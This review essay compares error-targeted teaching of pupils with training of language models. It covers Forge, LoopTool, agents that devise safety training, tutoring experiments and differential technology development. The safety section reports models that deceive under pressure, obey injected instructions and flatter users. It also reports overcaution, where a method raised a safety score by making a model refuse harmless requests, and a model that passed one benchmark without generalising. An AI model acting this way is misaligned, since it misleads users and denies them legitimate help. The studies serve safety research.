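| Negative: the correction does not apply | What is the professional name of the Oscars host born Caryn Elaine Johnson? | Whoopi Goldberg |
| Boundary: one condition changes | By what name is the *Back to the Future* actor known professionally? | Michael J. Fox |
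| Stress: distractions make the task harder | What is the full name of the musician who wrote "Manic Monday" as "Christopher"? (The text also describes other people called Prince.) | Prince Rogers Nelson |

With positive examples alone, the student might learn to give everyone's full legal name. The negative and boundary examples teach it to give the kind of name the question specifies. But as Yuan and Qian describe it, the original question didn't specify either kind, so the student couldn't have used this rule to work out which name was in the answer key. The original "failure" may be due more to a quirk of the answer key than to an error in reasoning.

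A second copy of the teacher checks that each new example has a correct answer and matches both the failure mode and the intended kind. Both copies can use the task's tools, such as a Wikipedia search. On four of the tests, 234 of 270 proposed examples passed.

To correct the search failures, the final instructions for AppWorld tell the agent to go through every page of results unless it needs only one item and has already found it. Forge doesn't record which examples led to this exception, so it may have come from the boundary examples or from GPT-5.5's general knowledge.

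### Forge's results

Yuan and Qian evaluated Forge on eight tests, including question answering, law, mathematics and AppWorld. Forge raised the student's average from 55.7% to 72.2%, while the best of three other methods for improving prompts reached 67.3%. Forge came first on six of the tests. On AppWorld, it raised the student's score from 66.6% to 84.7%. With a smaller student, Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 36.9% to 51.0%.

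The researchers also added Forge's parts one at a time:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 55.66 |
| Rewritten instructions | 64.17 |
| Rewritten instructions and examples based on random training tasks | 62.38 |
| The same, with failure modes to guide the examples | 68.24 |
| The same, with the four kinds of examples | 72.18 |

The version with random tasks is an untargeted control, which LoopTool lacked. New examples helped only when the teacher based them on failures. The slight drop with random examples may be due to chance, since most of the tests have about 100 questions. But the 9.8-point gap between random examples and the full method is too large to attribute to chance.

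The last row supports marking the limits of a correction, because the failure modes were already available in the row above. But it combines the negative and boundary examples with stress examples, which could have helped just by being harder. The table also doesn't show whether the teacher needed the descriptions of failure modes or only the failed tasks, because the version with failure modes included both.

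The examples were also useful outside Forge. For each of three tests, Yuan and Qian added 80 to 93 of them to the original training data and trained the student's weights by reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65% on questions that require several searches, from 69% to 73% on labelling financial figures, and from 43% to 51% on identifying criminal charges. The comparison students trained for the same number of steps but only on the original data, so some of these gains may come from more varied examples.

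### Agents that devise safety training

In LoopTool and Forge, the researchers designed the teaching method and the teacher model supplied the examples. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents devise the method as well. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work or hold a fellowship. The agents' task was to reduce ten kinds of unsafe or dishonest behaviour in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

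The researchers had chosen the failures beforehand and picked benchmarks to measure them, so only part of the agents' work was diagnosis. The agents didn't have to discover that a model was deceptive, for example. They had to work out why and find training that would change it. Four of the ten failures were:

| Failure | Behaviour | What was new in the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | A new dataset, with pressure over several turns |
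| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | A task in which the model uses tools |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They started with a survey of earlier research, which other agents had prepared, and shared their results. For each attempt, an agent proposed a method, wrote a short paper explaining it and trained the student for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then tested the student on three to five benchmarks. For each one, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the student had made:

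share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a score rises from 0.60 to 0.80, the student has closed half of the gap to 1.00. An agent's overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. With shares of 0.50 and 0.08 on two benchmarks, it is √(0.50 × 0.08) = 0.20, and if either share is zero, the overall score is zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by improving the student on only one benchmark.

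The rules forbade training the student on answers from Claude or any other stronger model, so the gains can't come from ordinary distillation. About three-quarters of the 1,601 proposed methods trained the student partly on text it had written itself.

Within these rules, the best method for reducing deception was to collect the student model's answers to neutral questions and train it to give the same answers under pressure. The student, Gemma-2-2B, correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked a neutral question. But it may answer differently if the user offers a tip for the answer they want, or asks it to continue a text that names Sydney as the capital. The agent that developed the method concluded that this pressure, rather than a lack of knowledge, was changing the model's answers.

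The agent also anticipated that a model trained to ignore pressure might learn to contradict every statement in its prompt, or to ignore legitimate instructions. The training data therefore pairs texts that differ only in whether a statement is true, so that the model learns to correct the false statement and accept the true one. Other examples reward it for following harmless instructions about format. The paired texts serve much the same purpose as Forge's boundary examples. The method closed 82% of the gap.

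### Tests on new benchmarks and larger models

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the student on a held-out benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose one of the leading methods for each failure and tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour. Petri rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10.

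The chosen methods did better than no training in almost every comparison. In three-turn conversations, the rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The rating for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, so a model that had closed most of the gap on the benchmarks still often deceived the auditor.

The same methods also produced gains in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Each larger model went through the training itself, so the result shows that a method can work on more than one model, but not that the models had the same faults for the same reasons.

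Results depended on having several benchmarks for each failure, because with only one, the student could learn to pass that test without becoming safer in general. When agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the student worse on a third.

The methods also lowered the student's score for following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the student's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

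A similar problem appeared in a longer experiment, in which agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once in GLM-4-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The method with the best safety score made the model refuse more harmless requests, so the researchers rejected it. A model can look safer just by refusing more often, which is another example of a correction applied too widely. The best acceptable method had less than half the rejected method's safety score.

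### Comparison with researchers' ideas

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of these failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

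The test favoured the agents because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts. With that many attempts, some of its lead is luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should build the benchmarks and refine the most promising methods that agents find.

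In another test, 30 groups of agents each started from one of the researchers' ideas, and another 30 chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so the researchers' ideas gave no measurable benefit.

For deception, the best human idea and the agents' method both trained the model to repeat its own honest answers under pressure. The human idea first tested the model and concentrated on the prompts where pressure led it to answer dishonestly. The agents' method used a fixed mix of examples and still scored higher. This isn't good evidence against targeting errors, because it compares only one pair of methods and the agents had many chances to improve theirs.

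### How much diagnosis the agents did

The agents started with a description of the failure, the student's score on each benchmark and a hint about how to improve it. They never saw the benchmark questions or the student's answers. In terms of the five levels, they began with a well-defined weakness and had to guess its cause from earlier research and their own experiments. The study has no control group of agents that received only the scores, so it can't show how much the descriptions helped.

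An ablation on sycophancy suggests that how the student was trained mattered more than which examples the agents wrote. When agents could create any training examples they liked but had to use ordinary fine-tuning, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Letting them also train the student to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and with no restriction on the training method they reached 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run.

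The teacher doesn't have to be stronger than the student for this kind of work. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on a general capability index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agents had been optimising that score, so the 65% isn't an independent test result.

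These agents could only work on failures that someone had already learned to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a new model may develop faults that were too rare or too mild in earlier models for anyone to build a benchmark. They propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a new fault into a reliable test, but someone would still have to notice the fault first.

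## Explaining errors to people, and how the machine cases compare

Anthropic's agents could work only on faults that someone had already noticed. Errors in school subjects are better documented, because researchers have been cataloguing pupils' wrong rules in arithmetic since the 1970s. Classes learn more when their teachers know the common misconceptions, but in two of the three comparisons described below, explaining a learner's own error worked no better than explaining the correct method.

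### Predicting which wrong answer pupils will choose

In *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning*, Sadler and colleagues (2013) studied 9,556 pupils of 181 American middle-school science teachers. The pupils answered the same 20 multiple-choice questions at several points in the school year. The teachers answered them too, and predicted which wrong answer pupils would choose most often.

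Philip Sadler and Gerhard Sonnert report pupils' answers to 20 questions in *Understanding Misconceptions*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers. One question asks what happened to the wax of a candle that has burned away. The right answer, that it turned into invisible gases, was chosen by 17% of pupils, while 59% thought it had all melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder. On 12 of the 20 questions, including this one, at least half of the pupils who were wrong chose the same wrong answer.

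On those twelve questions, the teachers gave the right answer 82.5% of the time but predicted the popular wrong answer only 42.7% of the time. Classes gained more on a question when the teacher knew both answers than when the teacher knew only the right one. On the other eight questions, knowing the right answer was enough for classes to gain. The average score rose only from 37.7% to 42.9% over the year. Pupils who did badly on a few reading and arithmetic questions made no significant gain on the twelve misconception questions, whatever their teacher knew.

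Teachers weren't assigned to classes at random, so those who could predict errors may simply have been better teachers. But a teacher's knowledge of misconceptions about electrical circuits had little to do with how well the class learned about chemical reactions, so general talent can't easily explain the pattern. Even so, a teacher who has spent years on circuits may know the usual errors and also have better lessons on circuits for other reasons. *The impact of high school life science teachers’ subject matter knowledge* (Chen, Sonnert and colleagues, 2020) found the same association in high-school biology, with the same limitation.

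These studies measured whether teachers knew which error was most common, not whether they could tell which pupil was making it. A teacher who knows the most common error can prepare one lesson for the whole class. In AToM's terms, this knowledge is the probability of each type of student before anyone has answered a question.

Teachers who got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer as their pupils. They could hardly have corrected that error, just as a teacher model can't correct an error it shares with its student.

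### Explaining the error or teaching the method again

*Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students* (Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues, 1989) compares two methods of human tutoring to find out whether diagnosing individual errors helps. In *model-based remediation*, the tutor identified the type of error and explained why it was wrong, while in *reteaching* the tutor explained the correct procedure whatever the type of error.

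In *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring*, Nicolson (1992) reports that both groups did better than pupils who got no extra help, but neither did better than the other. Sleeman and his co-workers inferred that an ordinary computer lesson would work as well as one that diagnoses errors. They limited this conclusion to teaching that mainly concerns rules and procedures.

Work on language models often assumes that teaching aimed at misconceptions produces larger gains than repeating the correct procedure. Liu and colleagues, who trained models to reproduce algebra misconceptions, say so when introducing their work. Sleeman's group tested almost exactly that claim, also in algebra, and found no difference between the two approaches.

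Diagnosis may have added little because it is hard to do reliably. Sleeman had worked on this problem in PIXIE, a tutoring program described in *Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities* (Moore and Sleeman, 1988). PIXIE worked out in advance the answer that each combination of correct and incorrect rules would give. When a pupil's wrong answer matched one of these, the program showed the faulty method and asked whether it resembled what the pupil had done. If the pupil agreed, PIXIE explained the error. Otherwise, it retaught the correct method.

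Sometimes two methods produced the same answer. Moore and Sleeman give a pair that agree on 3x + 4x = 21 but not on 6x + 3x = 36, so a second problem can distinguish them. Other pairs give the same answer whatever numbers are used. PIXIE's designers therefore made it compare the pupil's working with each method, and ask for more working if that didn't identify the method. But pupils could face a great deal of text before they got any help.

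Roderick Nicolson's own experiment had a more encouraging result. His arithmetic program, SUMIT, checked every step of a sum and recognised up to 20 kinds of error in each operation. For example, in 45 − 27 a child may take 5 from 7 and write 2 in the units column. Nicolson divided a class of nine-year-olds into two matched groups, and each child had two 30-minute sessions on subtraction. One group received a short message about the likely cause of each error, while the other was told to try again and got standard help after repeated errors.

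Scores rose by 0.75 standard deviations with diagnosis and 0.30 without it, but the groups were too small for that difference to be statistically significant. The number of systematic errors fell significantly more with diagnosis. Most of the advantage came from a few weak pupils, one of whom went from 5 out of 30 to full marks.

Nicolson suggests several reasons why SUMIT succeeded where the algebra tutors hadn't. One is that its messages were brief, whereas the algebra tutors' long explanations of errors left less time for reteaching the method. He also suggests that many errors by stronger pupils are slips, which they can find themselves once they know something is wrong. A simpler explanation is that a message such as "Remember to add in the 1 you've carried from the units" gives a child the next step, and the other group had to wait longer for that information. A fairer control would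 have given the correct next step just as promptly, without mentioning the error.

### Four kinds of feedback

Language models can now write an explanation for any wrong answer without a prepared list of errors. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested whether such explanations help. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 400 American adults who had failed a question about a farmer with 200 feet of fencing. The farmer is building a rectangular enclosure beside a river and needs no fence on the river side, so a correct equation is x + 2y = 200.

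The participants practised three related problems: a fence with a gate, a fence with internal dividers, and a fence whose sides cost different amounts. After each attempt, they received one of four kinds of feedback:

- The correct equation only.
- The correct equation with a generic explanation and a diagram, which were the same for everyone.
- All of this and, after a wrong answer, two or three sentences about the participant's own error, written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model from Google.
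- Socratic tutoring, a conversation in which the same model asked guiding questions. It gave the answer only if the participant had not found it after six replies.

Everyone took a test right afterwards. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, one had a missing side like the farmer's fence, and one combined several features. The table shows the average scores as percentages, the length of the practice session, and how strongly participants agreed, on a six-point scale, that the session was frustrating.

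| Feedback | Practised skills | Missing side | Combined | Minutes | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41 | 66 | 46 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Generic explanation | 48 | 64 | 41 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Personalised explanation | 42 | 60 | 36 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Socratic tutoring | 54 | 66 | 42 | 13.3 | 2.5 |

Personalised explanations showed no benefit over generic ones. The group that received personalised explanations scored 6 points lower on the practised skills, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the true effect could be anywhere from 0.44 standard deviations worse to 0.12 better. The experiment makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

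Both groups read the same explanation and only one also read about its errors, so this experiment isolates diagnosis more cleanly than most of the machine experiments do. Asher and colleagues point out that the personalised text may have been redundant after the generic explanation, or that the extra reading may have cancelled its benefit. A personalised explanation on its own might do better. Participants in the personalised group also read little about their errors, since they got about two of the three practice problems wrong on average and each error brought only a few sentences.

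Neither kind of explanation reliably improved learning more than the correct answer alone, although people who received explanations or tutoring rated their feedback as more helpful. Ratings were a poor guide to learning here, and they may be in Sherpa's case too, where high-school teachers preferred the replies of a model that had become worse at locating mistakes.

Participants who received Socratic tutoring scored 9 points, or 0.24 standard deviations, higher on the practised skills than the average of the two explanation groups. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit, and the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). Part of the gap comes from the personalised group's low score. Compared with the generic explanation group alone, the tutored participants scored 6 points higher. Tutoring brought no advantage on the other two questions.

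The tutor guided participants to a correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors, or 64%. Participants scored about 0.41 standard deviations higher on the practised skills for each error they resolved. This doesn't show that resolving errors caused the learning, because people who learn quickly would also resolve more of them.

One conversation shows how such a tutor can diagnose an error. The play yard in the problem had 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in one side, and the participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The participant may have forgotten a side or may have thought that a gate removes one. The tutor asked for the equation without a gate, and the participant correctly gave 2x + 2y = 500, which ruled out a forgotten side. When the tutor asked how the gate changed the equation, the participant removed a whole side again and gave an explanation that showed the error was about the gate.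 The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side, and the participant arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

It isn't clear that diagnosis made the difference, though. Socratic tutoring also gave people another attempt, broke the problem into smaller parts, encouraged them, and kept them working for nearly twice as long. No group spent the extra six minutes on more practice problems, which would be the natural untargeted control. Asher and colleagues propose this comparison. They also suggest writing the guiding questions in advance for common errors, to find out whether a language model is needed. Their results come from one short session on one skill, tested immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether the benefit lasts.

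### When pupils have to ask for help

The Socratic tutor stepped in after every attempt, but most AI tutors in schools wait for a question. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied one such tutor, Khanmigo, from the education non-profit Khan Academy, over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but withholds the answer. The researchers randomly chose one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy and Khanmigo in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades continued with their usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software.

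The programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. The estimated effect of taking part for a full year was 0.14. Sal Khan focuses on the last figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, a post on Khan Academy's blog. Khan founded Khan Academy and is its chief executive, but the organisation had no part in designing or running the trial.

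Oreopoulos and Low point out that practice on Khan Academy without the AI tutor produces gains of about the same size. The trial can't separate the effects of the tutor and the practice, but records from the second year suggest that pupils made little use of the tutor. Although 96% of them tried Khanmigo at least once, the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Chalkbeat, an education news site, reports that pupils also tried to persuade the tutor to give them the answers.

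A tutor can't diagnose a pupil's errors through conversation if the pupil doesn't write to it. In January 2026, Khan Academy set its AI tutor, Khanmigo, to open automatically on the exercise page, but the share of sessions in which pupils wrote to it didn't detectably change.

Requiring pupils to use a tutor may work better. Oreopoulos and Low describe a companion experiment in one class that varied whether pupils had access to an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right. The effect on a short test a week later was positive but small, and too uncertain to rely on.

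### The five levels in human teaching

The five levels of knowledge about an error apply to human teaching as well as to language models:

| Level | Teaching people | A similar machine method |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The generic explanation in the experiment by Asher and colleagues, identical after right and wrong answers | Ordinary distillation |
| Failed items | Reteaching a method after a wrong answer | LLM2LLM |
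| Weak skill | Khan Academy exercises chosen from a pupil's test scores in four areas of mathematics | IOA |
| Wrong step | SUMIT's messages about a particular step | LEMA |
| Wrong rule | PIXIE's account of a pupil's faulty method | AToM |

The methods for teaching people and models follow similar procedures at every level. PIXIE and AToM start with a list of wrong rules, work out which answer each rule predicts, and compare the predictions with what the learner wrote. SUMIT and the teacher model in LEMA look for the line where a solution goes wrong. Khan Academy and IOA test a learner on several skills and assign work on the weaker ones.

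Much human teaching belongs in the upper rows of the table. Reteaching ignores the particular error, yet it did as well as model-based remediation in the algebra studies. Sadler's teachers, who had taught for an average of 15.6 years, failed to predict more than half of the common wrong answers, and a typical whole-class lesson can't respond to each pupil's reasoning. A system such as LoopTool, whose teacher model reads every wrong answer, examines individual errors more closely than most classroom teachers have time to.

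Examining errors more closely hasn't always improved teaching, either for people or for language models. IOA did nearly as well in mathematics without its search for weak skills, and GPT-4 taught no better when it received AToM's diagnosis. Asher's participants showed no measurable gain from reading about their own errors. In all three cases, most of the improvement came from other parts of the teaching.

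### What the teacher can see

A teacher of people has to work from what learners write, say and do. A single wrong answer often fits several explanations, as PIXIE's designers found, and school tests usually record only the final answer. The teacher can ask learners what they were thinking, but this only helps if they are able and willing to explain, and pupils using Khanmigo seldom explained their thinking.

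Researchers can observe much more of a language model than of a student. They can obtain the probability it gave to every token, sample dozens of answers, and train a probe on its internal activity. This makes it easier to find where an error enters, but doesn't directly reveal the wrong rule behind it. To identify the rule, the teacher still needs another problem on which the possible rules give different answers, as PIXIE's designers did.

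It is also harder to tell whether a person's error is stable. A researcher can ask a model the same question fifteen times without any attempt affecting the next, but a child who is asked twice will probably suspect that the first answer was wrong. Teachers therefore have to use new problems, which test for a misconception better anyway.

The human studies don't always apply this test. When 59% of pupils choose the same wrong answer about a candle, the error is common, but any one of them might answer a different question about burning correctly. Asher's participants met each new type of problem only once before the test, so we can't tell whether their first wrong answers were slips or misconceptions. The evidence that a particular learner follows a wrong rule is not automatically stronger for people than for models.

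### Repairing errors and repeating lessons

In the tutoring experiment, only the Socratic group had to return to a problem and correct their answer. Some machine methods include a similar exercise. In one version of personalised distillation, for example, the student model repairs its own failed programs. But that version beat the basic one on only one of two programming tests, so the machine results don't show a general benefit from making the student work out the answer itself.

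A practical reason for the difference is that fine-tuning changes a model's weights whenever the update runs, whereas a person can look at a correct equation without taking it in. Having to answer a question keeps the person working on the problem. Asher and colleagues believe that correcting an error also builds confidence. Their Socratic group reported more interest and less frustration than the explanation groups, despite the longer session.

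The machine experiments have no equivalent of this kind of motivation. A student model trains on as many examples as the researchers supply and can't leave a lesson out of boredom or embarrassment. The nearest case is Sherpa's prompted students, whose responses often included complaints about unsuitable teaching but then continued with the problem. "Preference" also means something different in the two settings, because a person's preference affects whether they take part in the lesson at all, while Sherpa's gates only controlled which messages reached the student model.

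People and models both need protection from answers that come too early, and Sherpa's first gate and Khanmigo's rules provide it. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam taken without it. A version limited to tutoring-style help avoided the harm. The pupils had let the chatbot do work they needed to do themselves, much as a student model can score well by copying a leaked answer from its prompt.

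Repetition is much more practical with a model than with a person. LLM2LLM can retrain its student from scratch ten times, and a researcher can have a model attempt the same problem sixteen times before deciding that it has failed. Asking a pupil to repeat a problem that often would take up a lesson and probably exhaust the pupil's patience. The Socratic tutor cost only about 12 cents per participant, so the learner's time matters more than the price of the teacher's messages.

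But a model may need many more examples than a person. Liu and colleagues found that a model couldn't reliably learn ten misconceptions from between 5 and 80 examples of each, about as many as a teacher might collect from a class. The participant with the gate problem corrected one mistaken idea after three questions. These are different tasks, and a single corrected answer doesn't prove lasting learning, but methods that depend on many repetitions won't transfer easily to a classroom.

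### Forgetting and starting again from the same point

"Forgetting" also means different things in the two fields. People lose knowledge over time, so a test straight after the lesson probably overstates what they will remember a month later. A stored model stays the same over time, but it loses abilities when further training changes the weights they depend on, as Qwen3-8B did when trained on reference solutions to hard problems. A lesson taught through in-context learning is lost as soon as it leaves the prompt.

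A person who is forgetting a method needs to use it again after a delay, while researchers can limit forgetting in a model by mixing old examples into the new training data, making smaller corrections, or going back to a saved copy.

Saved copies also make better experiments possible. Sun and colleagues, for example, could measure the effect of a single question by starting from an identical copy of the student each time. A person can't return to the state they were in before a lesson, so researchers have to compare different people and rely on large groups to even out the differences.

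This makes small effects hard to detect. Scores on the practised skills in the tutoring experiment had a standard deviation of 37 points. With 100 people in each group, two groups taught the same way could easily differ by 5 points, so the 6-point gap between personalised and generic explanations is not good evidence that either is better. Experiments on models can avoid most of this noise, though their results still vary with the random choices made during training. Few have made full use of this advantage by giving one copy of a student model lessons based on its own errors and an identical copy the same number of lessons based on another student's errors.

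### Whether different learners need different teaching

If most learners make the same errors, a teacher can address those errors without diagnosing anyone. Sadler's results suggest that learners do share errors in school science, since one wrong answer dominated on 12 of the 20 questions. Liu and colleagues, citing earlier research by Payne and Squibb, note that a few algebra errors are common and many are rare, even within a single school. Individual diagnosis would then matter most for pupils with unusual misconceptions, who are the hardest to study because so few pupils share each one.

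Pupils may also differ in how much help they need. Nicolson saw the benefit of diagnosis mainly among weak pupils. Asher and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in test scores and didn't find one, although Socratic tutoring reduced the sense of effort and strain most among participants with less prior knowledge. All the participants had failed the opening question, so the experiment provides little evidence about more advanced learners.

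The clearest evidence that models benefit from individual teaching comes from personalised distillation, where a student model gained more from corrections of its own programs than from corrections of a smaller student's, although the two had failed different tasks. But Cetin and colleagues' explanations also helped a much larger student, which suggests that much good teaching material suits many models. A single diagnosis can serve every copy of the same model, whereas a teacher of people who finds one pupil's wrong rule still has to check whether the next pupil follows it.

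## Does misconception-aware teaching serve only people?

Methods for teaching people and models are very similar, yet better teaching might still benefit people much more. The strongest version of this claim is that some AI abilities help people but not autonomous systems, and that *misconception-aware teaching*, which finds a learner's wrong rule and explains why it fails, is one of them. On this view, only people hold misconceptions, because only people form beliefs about fractions or burning candles and act on them for years. Only people would need a patient explanation, because a developer can change a model's weights without persuading it of anything.

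This claim is mainly a proposition to test, since it is hard to find anyone who defends it in print. Chandar comes fairly close in *Learning is Augmentation*, arguing that AI tools for learning are a good investment in almost any future. The tools would raise productivity if AI otherwise disappoints, and help people retrain if machines take their jobs. Even if little work is left for people, knowledge would still be worth having for its own sake. But the essay is about employment and doesn't argue that teaching skill is useless to machines.

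### Why the order of technologies matters

The claim would matter most to people who want protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), called this strategy *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. Bostrom argued that a complete ban on a profitable technology is almost impossible to enforce, and that for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. Governments and funders have more influence over which technology comes first. In biology, for example, they can support vaccines and sensors while trying to delay biological weapons.

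In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes three ways one technology can make another safer. It can modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does for a power station. It can protect people without changing the source of the danger, as vaccines do. Or it can replace the risky technology, as solar power can replace coal. Sandberg's clearest current example is encryption that quantum computers can't break, which several organisations are trying to introduce before anyone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to read today's secrets.

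A better algebra tutor does none of these things. It could reduce danger only indirectly, by helping people understand and manage risks. Bostrom lists a similarly indirect case, intelligence augmentation, among the technologies worth promoting because it would help against many threats at once, though he concedes that it would also help people with bad aims. He calls an advance that helps attack and defence equally "neutral" from a security perspective. If misconception-aware teaching did not help machines, a funder could support it without worrying about speeding up dangerous AI systems, but it would be closer to neutral if it helped machines as much as people.

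Sandberg warns that it is often hard to predict who will use a discovery. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber. Teaching methods can also have unexpected users. IOA, for example, trains language models with a version of mastery learning, which Bloom devised for schools.

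Sandberg also points out that speeding up a good technology takes only one willing funder, while holding back a bad one requires everyone's cooperation. Similarly, once someone publishes a better way to diagnose pupils' errors, a single AI developer can adopt it for training models, whatever its inventors intended.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim is easier to test as three separate ones:

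| Version | What it says | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No machine use | Misconception-aware teaching does nothing for models | One case in which diagnosing a model's errors improved the model |
| Greater benefit to people | It helps people much more than it helps models | Similar benefits for both in a fair comparison |
| Human-only components | Some parts of it, such as lists of common human errors or skill in handling boredom and fatigue, help only people | A machine use for those parts |

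Economists have tried to sort AI tools by a similar question. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) distinguishes automation tools, such as dishwashers, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, which are useful only when a person is involved. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills more valuable, and they list faster learning among AI's possible benefits. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, also hopes the benefits will be widely shared but objects that their paper doesn't make clear what pro-worker AI is.

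One of Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples shows why abilities are harder to sort than products. Of the three AI tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance, two have opposite effects on the value of a technician's skill. One directs workers who have no special training, and its developers hope to replace those workers with robots. The other advises trained technicians and invents realistic faults for them to practise on. Yet both tools depend on working out what is wrong with an aircraft, and the practice cases could probably help to train the robots too. Similarly, the ability to find a wrong rule can go into many products, of which a tutor for people is only one.

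### Whether diagnosis has any machine use

Forge, which rewrites an agent's instructions, refutes the version of the claim that says misconception-aware teaching has no use for machines. Its agent scored 9.8 points higher when the teacher based new examples on diagnosed failures rather than random tasks. LoopTool turns failed tool calls into practice for agents, and the Anthropic agents looked for the causes of unsafe behaviour in other models. The students in all three cases are the kind of system that would gain nothing if the claim were true.

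Someone could save this version by defining misconception-aware teaching more strictly, as teaching based on the wrong rule behind a student's failures. Forge's results show that it helps to work from failures, but not that the teacher needed to describe the rule behind them. None of the experiments on language models has separated the benefit of knowing that rule from the benefit of knowing which problems the student failed. But under this definition, the benefit to people is also unproven. Sleeman's algebra pupils learned as much from a repeated explanation of the correct method as from an explanation of their own errors, and the experiment with 400 adults found no benefit from adding personalised explanations to generic ones.

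### Parts of teaching that may help only people

A catalogue of human errors seems like something machines can't use. Knowing that 59% of pupils think a candle's wax drips to the bottom of the holder helps a science teacher decide what to address, but it gives a developer almost no information about which questions a language model will get wrong.

Yet such catalogues have already been used to train models. Liu and colleagues' models became more accurate after training on pupils' algebra errors alongside correct solutions, although errors that no pupil has made might have worked as well. The MISTAKE project used school questions to train models to reproduce and explain wrong answers. Both groups of researchers had educational uses in mind, but the data still changed what the models could do.

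Managing motivation and fatigue is a stronger candidate for a teaching skill that serves only people. A good tutor notices when a child is tired, stops before the child gives up, and returns to the topic a few days later. Encouragement and rest don't affect how much a student model learns, so if developers made tutors better at judging when to take a break, that probably wouldn't improve the training of another model.

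But a machine can gain from knowledge about people without being the learner. An AI agent that sells products or negotiates contracts could use the same skill to keep a person talking. If it can also work out what that person wrongly believes, it could correct the belief or exploit it. This is possible whether or not models have misconceptions themselves, as long as they deal with people who do. The human-only version is therefore most defensible as a claim about learning, that some tutoring skills help people learn but don't help models learn.

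### The best defence of the claim

Misconception-aware teaching may benefit people more than models because people have fewer alternatives. A pupil who has misunderstood fractions can't study ten thousand worked examples instead, whereas developers can improve a model with more data, reinforcement learning or ordinary distillation. LoopTool's student overtook its larger teacher on a tool-use test after the first round of training, before the system had diagnosed any of its errors. Developers who couldn't diagnose errors would lose one method among many. Sandberg notes that one technology can make another unnecessary, as petroleum products did with whale oil. Cheap training data may likewise make much of the diagnosis of models unnecessary.

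This is a better argument than the claim that models have no use for diagnosis, because it is about how much slower AI development would be without diagnosis, which is what matters for differential technological development. But people have alternatives to diagnosis too. Sleeman's pupils did just as well without it when they heard the correct method again.

Defenders can also point to studies in which diagnosis accounts for little of a model's gain. Removing the search for weak skills from IOA reduced its student's improvement on one mathematics test by only about 8%. In LoopTool, examples based on errors beat an equal number of low-confidence requests by about one point or less. Diagnosis accounted for more of the gain in other studies. In DataEnvGym's simplest environment, about three-quarters of the average gain disappeared when the teacher no longer saw the student's errors. Forge lost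 more than half of its gain when random tasks replaced the failures. The studies differ too much in subject, student and control to explain why diagnosis seems to matter more in some settings than others.

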